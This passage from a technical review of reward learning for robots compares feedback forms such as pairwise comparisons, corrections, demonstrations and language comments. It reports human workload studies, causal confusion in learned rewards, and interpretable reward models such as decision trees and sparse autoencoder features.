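The earlier methods included OPRL and CLARIFY, which choose which recorded segments to ask about. On these tasks, learning a good representation first helped more than choosing questions well. In a separate test on the quadruped tasks, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. The method still beat the best earlier method on these tasks when 20% of the answers were reversed.

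The advantage was smaller with comparisons from real people. On two datasets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, the method scored 70 and 89, versus 76 and 75 for an earlier method. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the best competing method.

Learning a representation greatly reduces the number of answers needed in some tasks, but it can't fill gaps in the recordings. In one of the point tasks, the goal was a corner that the recordings rarely visited. The method scored 6 out of 1,000 there, while the earlier methods that chose their questions scored 53 and 78. All three scores are very poor, which suggests that no choice of questions could make up for the missing behavior.

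### Seeking out behavior worth asking about

A machine that can still act in the world can fill such gaps itself. UBP2, a method from Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, plans for experience that will be useful to learn from. It trains several models of the reward, of how the world responds to actions, and of the long-term value of each situation. Where the models disagree, the machine is uncertain. When it plans, it adds this uncertainty to the predicted reward as a bonus:

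score = predicted reward + λᵣ · (reward uncertainty) + λ\_d · (uncertainty about the world),

summed over the planned steps, plus the estimated value of the final situation and a bonus for its uncertainty. The algorithm adjusts the sizes of the bonuses as it learns. It also prefers to ask about pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty. Once it has used up its allowance of questions, it stops exploring and follows the policy it has learned.

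This addresses the problem of a reward model underrating good behavior. A robot that had always carried the mug past the laptop at the same distance would try other distances, and the person could then say which they preferred. On most of the robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark, UBP2 succeeded earlier than methods without these bonuses. It needed no earlier recordings, but its preferences came from the simulator's true reward.

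Exploration requires the machine to train and run many models, and to try actions whose results it can't predict. Trying such actions is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous when the machine is handling hot coffee or is an exoskeleton with a person inside. Learning from recordings avoids this danger, but the machine can then ask only about what the recordings contain.

### Answers from another AI model

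Developers can also get answers faster instead of asking for fewer of them. Biyik and colleagues note that researchers have successfully inferred rewards from the preferences of vision-language models, using the same choice model as for people. Katkuri and colleagues similarly had a vision-language model judge images of a robot arm. At a million answers per second, finding the best of 1.1 trillion trajectories with unrelated rewards would take about 13 days, while a person would need 100,000 years or more.

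If an AI model answers the questions in place of people, the answers show the model's preferences, and developers still have to check whether people share them. Asking the model again won't correct a mistake that it makes consistently. A model also can't feel from a video whether an exoskeleton is comfortable, and Tucker's volunteers didn't all like the same kind of gait.

Checking the reward model takes far fewer human answers than training it. With 100 randomly chosen comparisons, developers can estimate to within about ten percentage points how often the model agrees with people. That estimate applies only to the kinds of behavior in the sample, so they need to check again when training produces new ones.

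## What each form of feedback asks of people, and what combining forms gains

A form of feedback can be easy to give because it takes little strength, thought or time per answer, because few answers are needed, or because it requires no special skill. These advantages don't always go together. Clicking on the better of two videos takes little strength, but someone may have to do it hundreds of times. One push on a robot's arm may teach more than one click, but the person has to know where the arm should go.

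### Effort, time and skill

The clearest measured difference between forms of feedback is in physical effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people compare pairs of simulated robot motions on a screen and rate their workload on a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100. They compared these ratings with those from their earlier *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), in which 12 other people gave corrective demonstrations, guiding a real arm by hand to show the robot again how to do something it had learned badly.

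| Workload | Comparing pairs | Corrective demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. The two groups were small and separate, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in overall workload. People also gave different amounts of feedback, answering ten questions per task in one study and giving three demonstrations per task in the other. A push that changes part of a motion should take less strength than guiding the arm through all of it, so 31.7 is probably too high for an ordinary correction.

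Comparisons sometimes take more mental effort than other forms of feedback. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had 144 people teach in four ways: demonstrating, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two options, and marking the best part of a single example. Half taught a simulated spacecraft to land between two flags, and the other half taught a program to caption photographs.

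In the landing task, people took longer to choose between two videos than to fly the spacecraft themselves, and they were less confident in their choices. They also found choosing more mentally demanding than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Marking the best part of a flight was the slowest and most demanding method. Even so, people ranked choosing between two options second of the four methods in both tasks, behind demonstrations for landing and behind thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for captions.

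Koppol and colleagues also measured mental effort less subjectively, by having people press a key whenever a circle turned pink. People react more slowly when their minds are busy. When working with captions, people reacted fastest while marking the best part of an example, although they rated this task the hardest. They also spent the longest on it, which may have given them more chances to watch the circle.

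People needed only four keys to fly the spacecraft, so demonstrating with a seven-jointed arm may be much harder. The experiment also didn't include corrections or longer rankings. Koppol and colleagues group corrections with marking the best part, because both let people choose which moments to respond to, but pushing an arm away from a laptop is very different from moving a slider along a video.

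The number of possible orders is a poor guide to how hard a ranking is. The researchers expected effort to grow with the number of possible responses, which rises from two for ranking a pair to 720 for ranking a list of six. But demonstrations have by far the most possible responses and were among the easiest to give, probably because people don't consider every possible flight before they start flying.

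People spend much of the time per answer watching. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds to compare clips of a second or two, while Jain's users spent about a minute on each piece of feedback. If watching takes up nearly all the time, rankings are more efficient than pairwise comparisons, because an error-free ranking of five motions conveys up to 1.4 bits per motion watched, compared with 0.5 for a pair. People may need to replay some of the five motions to remember them, though, which would reduce this advantage.

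Each comparison or rating is quick to give, but Bıyık (2025) warns in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that they may take many more rounds than demonstrations, which is itself impractical for ordinary users.

Corrections require the most skill of the three forms, but comparisons require some too, because people have to notice the difference that matters. One user in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found it hard to tell what the robot's questions were about. In that study, people gave demonstrations and then answered preference questions. They rated the robot that learned from both as significantly better at its task than one that learned from demonstrations alone, but not significantly easier to teach.

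### Asking about what people taught badly

Merker and colleagues designed their questions to avoid this confusion. Their starting point is that people can't attend to everything at once, so they teach some features well and others badly. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep it well away from the laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby. Asking for another demonstration puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to show that feature, so the robot asks them to compare motions instead. The method has four steps:

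1. The robot sorts its features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they taught badly and those that don't matter. It finds the badly taught ones from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and a language model picks out irrelevant ones, such as distance from an apple.
2. It changes its beliefs about the weights to match. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the badly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The result is called the informed prior.
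3. It chooses the pair of motions with the highest information gain. Since it is now most uncertain about the badly taught features, it tends to choose motions that differ in those.
4. It tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that feature when they compare the motions.

The second step matters because a bad demonstration can leave the robot confident in a wrong weight. Suppose the robot with the mug has learned the right weight for height but assigns a 90% probability to a laptop weight of +1 and only 10% to the true value, −2. It shows the person two motions at the same height, one 0.8 closer to the laptop, and the person prefers the farther one. With β = 1, this answer raises the probability of the true weight from 10% to 23%. If the robot had first discarded what it learned about the laptop and started from 50%, the same answer would have raised it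 to 73%. Starting from 10%, the robot needs four such answers to reach at least 73%.

For the fourth step, the researchers gave each feature its own rationality parameter. The probability that the person prefers motion A to motion B is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Σ βₗ · wₗ · (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B))),

where the sum runs over the features. When the robot asks the person to focus on the laptop, it sets βₗ to zero for every other feature, on the assumption that the person will ignore them.

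Merker and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people in 20 situations, each with one or two badly taught features. They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the motions it ranked highest. The informed prior scored 13.0% higher on average after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than a standard method that kept everything it had learned from the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, in a situation where a robot carrying a kitchen utensil had learned badly both how far to stay from a person and where to point the utensil.

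The explanations did not always help in these simulations. When only one feature was badly taught, the robot did well after a few questions and then got worse. People who look only at the distance from the laptop can teach the robot to stay away from it, but not how much extra height staying away is worth.

In the study with 12 people, the researchers told participants what the robot should do: keep the mug upright and close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. Each participant answered ten questions on each of two tasks, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward. Each had about the same benefit by itself, and the two together worked best. The explanations also significantly reduced workload, while the informed prior had no effect on it:

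| Average workload (0–100) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prior | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 17.2 |

When the robot explained its questions, participants gave more useful answers and found the questions easier to understand and answer, which is an unusual combination. But they didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One participant liked balancing the features without help, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot named over the others.

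The study tested the method under favorable conditions. A program provided the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had left out. A real robot could misidentify that feature and discard something it had learned correctly. In the simulations, such mistakes made the robot's behavior worse until it had asked enough questions to recover. In a further test, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen, with a box on the counter standing in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the new method kept the knife much farther from it after ten questions than the standard method did.

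### Comparing forms under controlled errors

Even if comparisons are easy to give, other forms of feedback might be easier to learn from. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and three colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks, including running and highway driving. A program supplied six forms of feedback: ratings, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description is a score for a whole group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference is a choice of the better of two such groups.

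When the feedback contained no errors, the two descriptive forms generally led to the best behavior, with exceptions such as a swimming task on which demonstrations did best. Across the tasks, other forms matched or beat comparisons. Metz and colleagues then added errors of similar size to each form. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their agreement with the true reward, while those learned from descriptions lost less. Rewards learned from demonstrations agreed less with the true reward to begin with, but errors affected them less.

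Moderate errors in corrections sometimes improved the final behavior. Metz and colleagues suspect they kept the reward model from becoming too certain about pairs of nearly equal options. How well the learned reward matched the true one was also a poor guide to behavior. Some simulated humanoids moved almost as well as an expert even though their learned rewards matched the true one badly.

These results show how much can be learned from each form of feedback when somebody can supply it, but not how much work supplying it takes. Each correction was an expert's performance from the same starting point, and the program kept it only if it was better than the original. Few people could match that with a push. Each form also had 10,000 examples. At the speeds Christiano and Jain recorded, a person would need roughly 8 to 14 hours to make 10,000 comparisons and more than 180 hours to make 10,000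 corrections. Descriptions would be hard to collect at all, because people would have to judge abstract groups of situations.

Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. On one running task, this worked as well as the best single form of feedback, but on a walking task it did no better than a single form did on average. A poor reward model can make the average prediction worse, and this method doesn't let one form of feedback correct what the robot has learned from another.

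### Training one reward on everything

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey instead train a single reward model on every form of feedback. They assume that what a person shows the robot is better than similar motions the person could have shown. The robot creates these alternatives by adding smooth, random bends to the person's trajectory.

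Write P(x ≻ y) for the Bradley–Terry probability that x is better than y, and x̃ for a randomly bent copy of x. Each piece of feedback adds a term to the loss:

- A demonstration D adds −log P(D ≻ D̃).
- A correction from R to H adds −log P(H ≻ R) − log P(H ≻ H̃).
- A preference for A over B adds −log P(A ≻ B).

Each term with bent copies is an average over many of them. Preferences don't use bent copies, because the better of two motions may still be a bad one. For corrections, R and H cover only the part of the motion that the person changed. A ranking adds one term for every pair in it. The reward model is a neural network that doesn't need features chosen in advance.

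The bent copies provide extra training examples without extra work for the person, but they bring back an assumption that coactive learning avoids, which is that the corrected motion is better than its bent copies. In the mug example, the first part of the correction's loss is 0.18 under the true weights, because H is better than R. Suppose that one bent copy of H has features (0.8, 1.1) and so a true reward of −3, compared with −3.4 for H. The second part of the loss is then 0.91. The person improved the motion but not as much as possible, so training on that copy penalizes the robot for having the right reward.

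The method still worked well in simulation. When each robot received six interactions, the one that received two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences had significantly lower regret than those that received only one or two of these forms. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone or preferences alone. Mehta and Losey attribute the advantage of corrections over demonstrations to timing. The robot received all the demonstrations at once, but it updated its reward between corrections, so each correction could address its latest mistakes.

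Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, staying away from the user, or scooping and pouring. Each person used the new method and three others, with six interactions for each. The new method had significantly lower regret than two of the others on all three tasks, and significantly lower regret than the third on one. Participants also rated it the best learner.

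However, participants did not find giving feedback in three forms significantly easier, and they didn't like the variety significantly more. The experiment with people also can't show how much the mix of forms contributed, because the competing methods used different learning algorithms as well as different feedback. Two of those methods also took more than 15 minutes per task instead of about ten, which may have lowered their ratings.

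### Saying what should change

A person who tells a robot to go "slower near the table" gives feedback that is partly a correction, because they choose what should change and in which direction, and partly a preference, because they don't have to produce the new motion. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this comparative language in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*.

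The robot first has to learn what such comments mean. Hirota and colleagues train it on pairs of recorded motions, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. One neural network turns each motion into a vector φ, and another turns each sentence into a vector ψ. Training adjusts both networks so that ψ points in the same direction as φ(second motion) − φ(first motion).

When someone comments on a motion R, the robot adds the two lists to get φ(R) + ψ, which represents an imaginary motion with the requested change. It then learns from two comparisons, assuming that the imaginary motion is better than R and better than the motions that other comments would have produced, since the person could have made one of those comments instead.

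The second comparison can mislead the robot. Suppose the person watches the mug follow R, with features (3, 1), and says "lower". That is the more useful comment, because lowering the mug all the way would gain 3, while moving it completely clear of the laptop would gain only 2. But the robot compares equal steps, and one unit lower gives a reward of −4, while one unit farther from the laptop gives −3. The robot therefore wrongly takes the comment as evidence that height matters more per unit than the laptop does. Hirota's simulated people chose their comments in a similar way, based on what mattered and how far off it was, and the second comparison still improved learning on average.

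Ten people then taught a real arm to take a spoon from a hook above a pan on a stove. Each gave 20 comments in one session and 20 pairwise comparisons in another, and rated the robot's best motion after every five answers. The robot learned significantly faster from comments. In a survey afterward, participants rated the language method 23.9% higher on average. They also spent 11.3% less time on each comment than on each comparison, even though they had to type. Bıyık describes learning from language as almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons, because people watch only one motion, but the time saved per answer in this study was much smaller. Eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, and six found comments convenient.

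Before anyone could use the system, the researchers had to record 321 motions and match them with descriptions of speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. The comments they studied mostly changed one of these at a time, so "slower" would be much easier for the robot to interpret than "slower near the table", which depends on both speed and position.

### Which form to ask for first

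*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* includes a proof that asking for demonstrations before preferences is at least as informative as any other order. The robot chooses its preference questions but not what a person demonstrates, so it can ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

Simulations support this order. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations provided a lot of information at first and then very little, while comparisons provided it more slowly but for longer. In *INQUIRE* (2022), Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues let a robot choose the form with the highest information gain for each of 20 questions. In three of four simulated problems, it asked for a demonstration first and then almost entirely for preferences. In the fourth, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to preferences.

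A correction or demonstration can therefore give the robot a rough idea of the reward, which comparisons then refine. Further demonstrations from the same starting point would be nearly identical and teach it little. In these simulations, though, the teacher always gave the best answer. Kaufmann and colleagues describe research showing that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people are reliable, and that comparisons work better when people make more mistakes. So someone who can't control the arm well may do better starting with comparisons.

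The best order also depends on the effort each form takes. Fitzgerald and colleagues tried assigning effort values of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a preference and 5 to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The robot then asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down more often. But the researchers assumed these values instead of measuring them. Their formula also divides information by the logarithm of the effort, so a demonstration that takes four times as much effort as a thumbs-up has to provide only about 1.9 times as much information to be chosen. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also accounts for how likely the person is to respond in the requested form. People may also choose well for themselves, as Jain's users did when they turned to moving the arm on harder tasks.

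Very few studies compare forms of feedback using the same amount of human time. Mehta and Losey gave every method six interactions, although guiding a robot arm through a task usually takes longer than choosing between two motions. Hirota and colleagues come closest to doing so. Their robot learned more from 20 comments than from 20 comparisons, and the comments took less time, so it would also have learned more from comments if both sessions had been equally long. This doesn't count the time the researchers spent preparing the recordings and descriptions.

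## Whether easy feedback makes the learned reward harder to read

People can pick the better of two motions without explaining their choice. This makes comparisons easy to give, but the machine has to infer the reason, often with a neural network that may contain billions of numbers nobody can interpret. Corrections take more skill to give, but a robot that scores them on named features learns a short list of weights that anyone can inspect. This suggests that rewards learned from easier feedback are harder to understand.

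The short list has its own cost, because somebody had to name the features first.

### One answer, several reasons

Suppose again that the person prefers H, with features (1, 1.2), to R, with features (3, 1). The true weights, (−1, −2), make H better by 1.6. So do weights of (−0.8, 0), for someone who doesn't care about the laptop, and (0, 8), for someone who wants the coffee as near the laptop as possible. With β = 1, all three give this answer a probability of 0.83, so the robot can't use it to choose between them. A robot with the second set of weights wouldn't avoid carrying the mug over the laptop, and one with the third would take a detour to do so. A neural network could fit the answer in even more ways, since H may also be smoother or shorter than R.

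A push from R to H doesn't come with a reason either, so it is just as ambiguous. Jain, Bajcsy and their colleagues learned readable rewards from corrections because the designers had named the features. Sadigh and colleagues learned equally readable weights from comparisons, while Mehta and Losey trained a neural network on corrections. Designers can therefore choose the form of feedback and the form of the reward separately.

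### Rewards that predict choices for the wrong reason

A reward that nobody can read may predict people's choices well and still be badly wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program generated the answers from a known true reward. The researchers tested each network on comparisons of new trajectories, then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

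| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failed behavior above the successful behavior, so the fault lay in the rewards rather than in the robots' training. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded motions brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front, so moving it farther back almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward this backward movement, and the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, faster joint movement was slightly correlated with higher reward in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

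Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it to a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A player trained on that game may learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

Removing irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, because the robot needed the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In a separate feeding test, leaving information about the food out of the reward model cut the success rate from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. For scratching, more data and larger networks didn't solve the problem, but adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch sharply improved performance. Naming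 the right feature can therefore help the machine learn, as well as help people read the learned reward.

Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of these failures. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the answers, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behavior than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) points out that with an opaque reward, developers have to train a whole policy before they can find out whether it matches what people want. They might spot a mistake in a readable reward before training the policy.

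### Rewards in the form of a tree

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned readable rewards from ordinary comparisons. Their reward is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as whether the mug is above 15 cm. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds a fixed reward. The algorithm builds the tree in four steps:

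1. It estimates a total score for each trajectory, giving higher scores to those that people preferred more often.
2. It sets the reward of each leaf to the average score per moment of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by how long each one spends there.
3. It splits leaves in two, each time choosing the test that best separates moments in high-scoring trajectories from moments in low-scoring ones, until the tree reaches a maximum size.
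4. It prunes the tree to the size that best balances agreement with people's answers against the number of leaves.

Suppose R and H each last ten moments, and the first step gives them totals of −10 and 0. R spends eight moments above 15 cm and two below, and H does the reverse. The leaf for high positions gets a reward of

(8 × (−1) + 2 × 0) / 10 = −0.8,

and the leaf for low positions gets −0.2. The robot has learned to keep the mug low, and a person can read this at a glance. But the second step gives every moment of a trajectory equal credit, so the tree could also have rewarded anything else that H did more often than R.

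Bewley and Lecue tried the method on four simulated tasks, using about 600 answers per task, which would take a person roughly an hour to give. Robots trained on answers generated from the true reward did as well as robots trained directly on that reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. Robots trained on answers from 62 people still did well at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed to cross a maze or drive a car reliably to its goal.

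The researchers found what had gone wrong with the car by reading its tree. The first two tests sensibly rewarded being close to the goal, but later ones penalized leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so in the recordings it mostly reached goals that lay straight ahead and rarely left the corridor on the way. The tree had learned to reward this habit as if it were success. Being able to read the tree didn't prevent this causal confusion, but it let the researchers find the faulty rules and trace them to unbalanced data.

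*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, compared trees with neural networks on harder tasks. It used 1,000 simulated comparisons to teach an aircraft to follow another, chase it or land beside it. It measured the performance lost by using the learned reward instead of the true one, where 0% means no loss and 100% means doing no better than random behavior. The typical loss with a tree was 12% for following, 4% for chasing and 5% for landing. Neural networks did better on all three, with losses of 0% for following and 1% for landing. The gap tended to narrow when there were fewer answers or more of them were wrong.

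The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough to read in full. One 17-leaf tree for chasing used all four features of the true reward and captured the altitude below which the aircraft should not fly, but not the ideal distance to the other aircraft. It also used some features that the true reward didn't contain. Bewley and colleagues could trace the penalty for flying too low to 30 moments in four trajectories, and to 49 comparisons in which the trajectory that stayed higher was preferred. They found that one leaf that looked wrong was based on a single moment of one flight.

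These trees still need named features to test, such as altitude. In *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, Kalra and Brown also learned trees from images, and reported preliminary evidence that a tree's structure helps in judging how well the reward matches what people want.

### Asking for the reason

A robot can also ask people why they chose as they did. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. They assumed that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

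P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β · |w\_f · (φ\_f(H) − φ\_f(R))|).

Under the true weights, height contributes 2 to the difference between H and R, and the laptop contributes 0.4. With β = 1, the person names height with probability 0.83. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop would name height equally often, but someone who wants the coffee near it would do so only 17% of the time. If the three earlier sets of weights start out equally likely, the answer "height" lowers the probability of the third from 33% to 9%. To tell the other two apart, the robot has to show motions that differ more in their distance from the laptop.

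Ten people taught a simulated car their preferred driving style twice, once by answering 20 questions accompanied by feature questions and once by answering 20 without them. In new situations, they picked the style learned with feature questions over the other 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people also compared motions more consistently when they had to name a feature, perhaps because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few ways. They reported that the extra questions helped them understand how the car worked.

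In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also learned from what people leave out. They asked people which option was better overall and on each feature, and had them describe the features that mattered. The algorithm treats the features a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and creates new comparisons by swapping their values.

If the person says that only height mattered, the algorithm swaps the laptop values to create R′, with features (3, 1.2), and H′, with features (1, 1). It records H′ as better. Starting from weights of (0, −2), one training step on both comparisons with η = 0.5 gives (−1.00, −1.98), compared with (−0.60, −1.94) from the original comparison alone. With the reason included, the robot learns more about height, and the error in the laptop weight falls by two-thirds, from 0.06 to 0.02.

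However, a person might mention only height when the laptop mattered even more to them. If R had features (3, 2.5) and H had (1, 1), swapping their laptop values would create a pair that the person would rank the other way.

Peng and colleagues tested three kinds of question with 36 people, 12 for each kind, who judged 30 pairs of imaginary mushrooms. Answers that included both feature comparisons and descriptions led to better rewards than overall comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered. People who compared features without describing which ones mattered took significantly longer and were more frustrated than those who made only overall comparisons. Those who also gave descriptions were not significantly slower or more frustrated, although they had more to do. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that descriptions add no time or frustration. The researchers also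 gave participants the reward function to use, so they knew exactly why one mushroom was better, while someone judging real motions may have only a vague idea.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People can also infer what a robot has learned from the questions it asks. Suppose the robot already knows to avoid the laptop but is unsure about height. It might learn most by asking a person to compare a low motion that avoids the laptop with a high one that passes over it. The person could reasonably conclude that the robot hasn't learned about the laptop either. Two motions that both avoid the laptop but differ in height would give a more accurate impression.

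Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, turned this idea into a rule for choosing questions:

score = information gain + λ · b(z\*).

Here z\* describes what the robot has learned, as the average and spread of each feature across the motions it would currently choose. The term b(z\*) estimates how strongly a person would believe that the robot has learned z\* after seeing the last few questions, assuming that people expect the motions in a question to resemble what the robot has learned. The designer sets λ, the weight given to informing the person. As the robot learns, the information gain shrinks toward zero, so it increasingly chooses questions that show the person what it has learned.

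In an online study, 50 people watched questions chosen only to show what the robot had learned, and correctly identified the features it was uncertain about. Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, once with the combined rule and once with information gain alone. They found the combined rule's questions easier to answer and more revealing, and rated the arm's final behavior about the same for both.

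In another study with ten other people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With the combined rule, participants noticed that the robot hadn't learned this and recognized what it had learned. With information gain alone, they were unsure about everything. In another task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six with the combined rule, but answered all 12 with information gain alone. The combined rule therefore saved people effort and made the robot easier to understand, contrary to the supposed tradeoff.

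### Readable accounts of preferences about text and films

Nobody can list in advance everything that might make one language model response better than another. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model suggest the features. It wrote reasons why someone might choose each option in a pair, then condensed them into a few named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas and "emotional depth" for films. It also compared options on each dimension, and the researchers used these judgments to find a matching direction in the space of 4,096-number vectors that represented the options' text. The method then learned one weight per dimension from a person's choices.

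About 450 people made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and a similar number made 20 choices between films. In some groups, the program also showed what it had inferred from each choice, and people could either keep or remove each inference or change how much they were said to like something. The researchers measured how these steps changed accuracy on choices that the model had not learned from:

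| Change | Dilemmas (percentage points) | Films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Also letting people change the degree of liking | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not. The named dimensions also predicted choices about as well as, or better than, the ten directions in which the options varied most, so using readable dimensions did not reduce accuracy in that comparison. People's edits helped most when the model had seen few choices.

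People who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the summary that took their edits into account, although the edits hadn't made its predictions more accurate. People's approval of a summary is therefore not reliable evidence that it describes their preferences better. The dimensions may also miss a lot. In one case, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between language model responses, and the researchers didn't use human participants to test how well these dimensions predict choices.

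Other methods look for readable features in existing datasets. Several use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity inside a neural network, or the numbers that represent a text, as a combination of a few features from a large set, each ideally with a single meaning. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders on seven human feedback datasets to find which preferences the data could measure and which ones people had expressed. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts, such as using headers and several paragraphs, accounted for much of the preference signal in each dataset. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead compresses the choices in a preference dataset into written principles and uses AI annotators to evaluate them. People can inspect these principles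 for unwanted biases.

Some researchers build readable features into the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains a model on ordinary comparisons and produces scores that developers can trace to a small number of features. *SparseRM* (2025) also uses such features and trains far fewer parameters than a traditional reward model. The people who supply the comparisons don't have to do anything extra, but someone still has to work out what each feature means.

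Written criteria, like those DeepSeek uses, are readable from the start. But a language model still decides whether a response meets them, and nobody can tell from its weights how it decides. In the medical example described earlier, readable criteria didn't stop the training score from becoming misleading.

### Reading a reward and predicting behavior

A list of weights or a small tree is the reward itself, so someone who reads it sees everything the machine is trying to maximize. An explanation of a neural network is only a partial description. Tien and colleagues used maps of how each input affected the learned reward to find out why the reaching robot spun its arm. The maps correctly showed that the reward rose with joint speed, but the researchers already had the failed behavior and the true reward to compare them with. An account of a dataset describes the reward even less directly,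 because a reward model trained on that data may rely on something else, as the feeding robot's did.

Even a fully readable reward doesn't tell people exactly how a machine will behave. The car's tree gave its highest reward for reaching the goal, but one car learned early on to avoid the penalties and then mostly collected smaller rewards elsewhere. To predict this, a person would have needed to know how the car explored as well as what it was rewarded for. The linear reward that Bajcsy's robot learned from pushes didn't make the robot easier to anticipate either, but participants never saw the reward's weights, and seeing them might have helped.

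Whether people can read a learned reward depends much more on the form of the reward model than on the form of feedback. For example, comparisons can produce a readable decision tree, while corrections can produce a neural network that people can't read. Feedback matters mainly because it can include the reasons for a choice, which make the reward more likely to be right.

Readable rewards still have drawbacks, but much of the extra work falls to designers, who have to find good features, rather than to the people who give feedback. Simple rewards may also fit people's preferences less well. The trees did somewhat worse than neural networks at flying aircraft, and a linear function did much worse than a network in the 2026 study of corrections. Teaching a robot a missing feature by guiding its arm reduces the work of finding features, but the learned feature is a small neural network, so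 only its name is readable.
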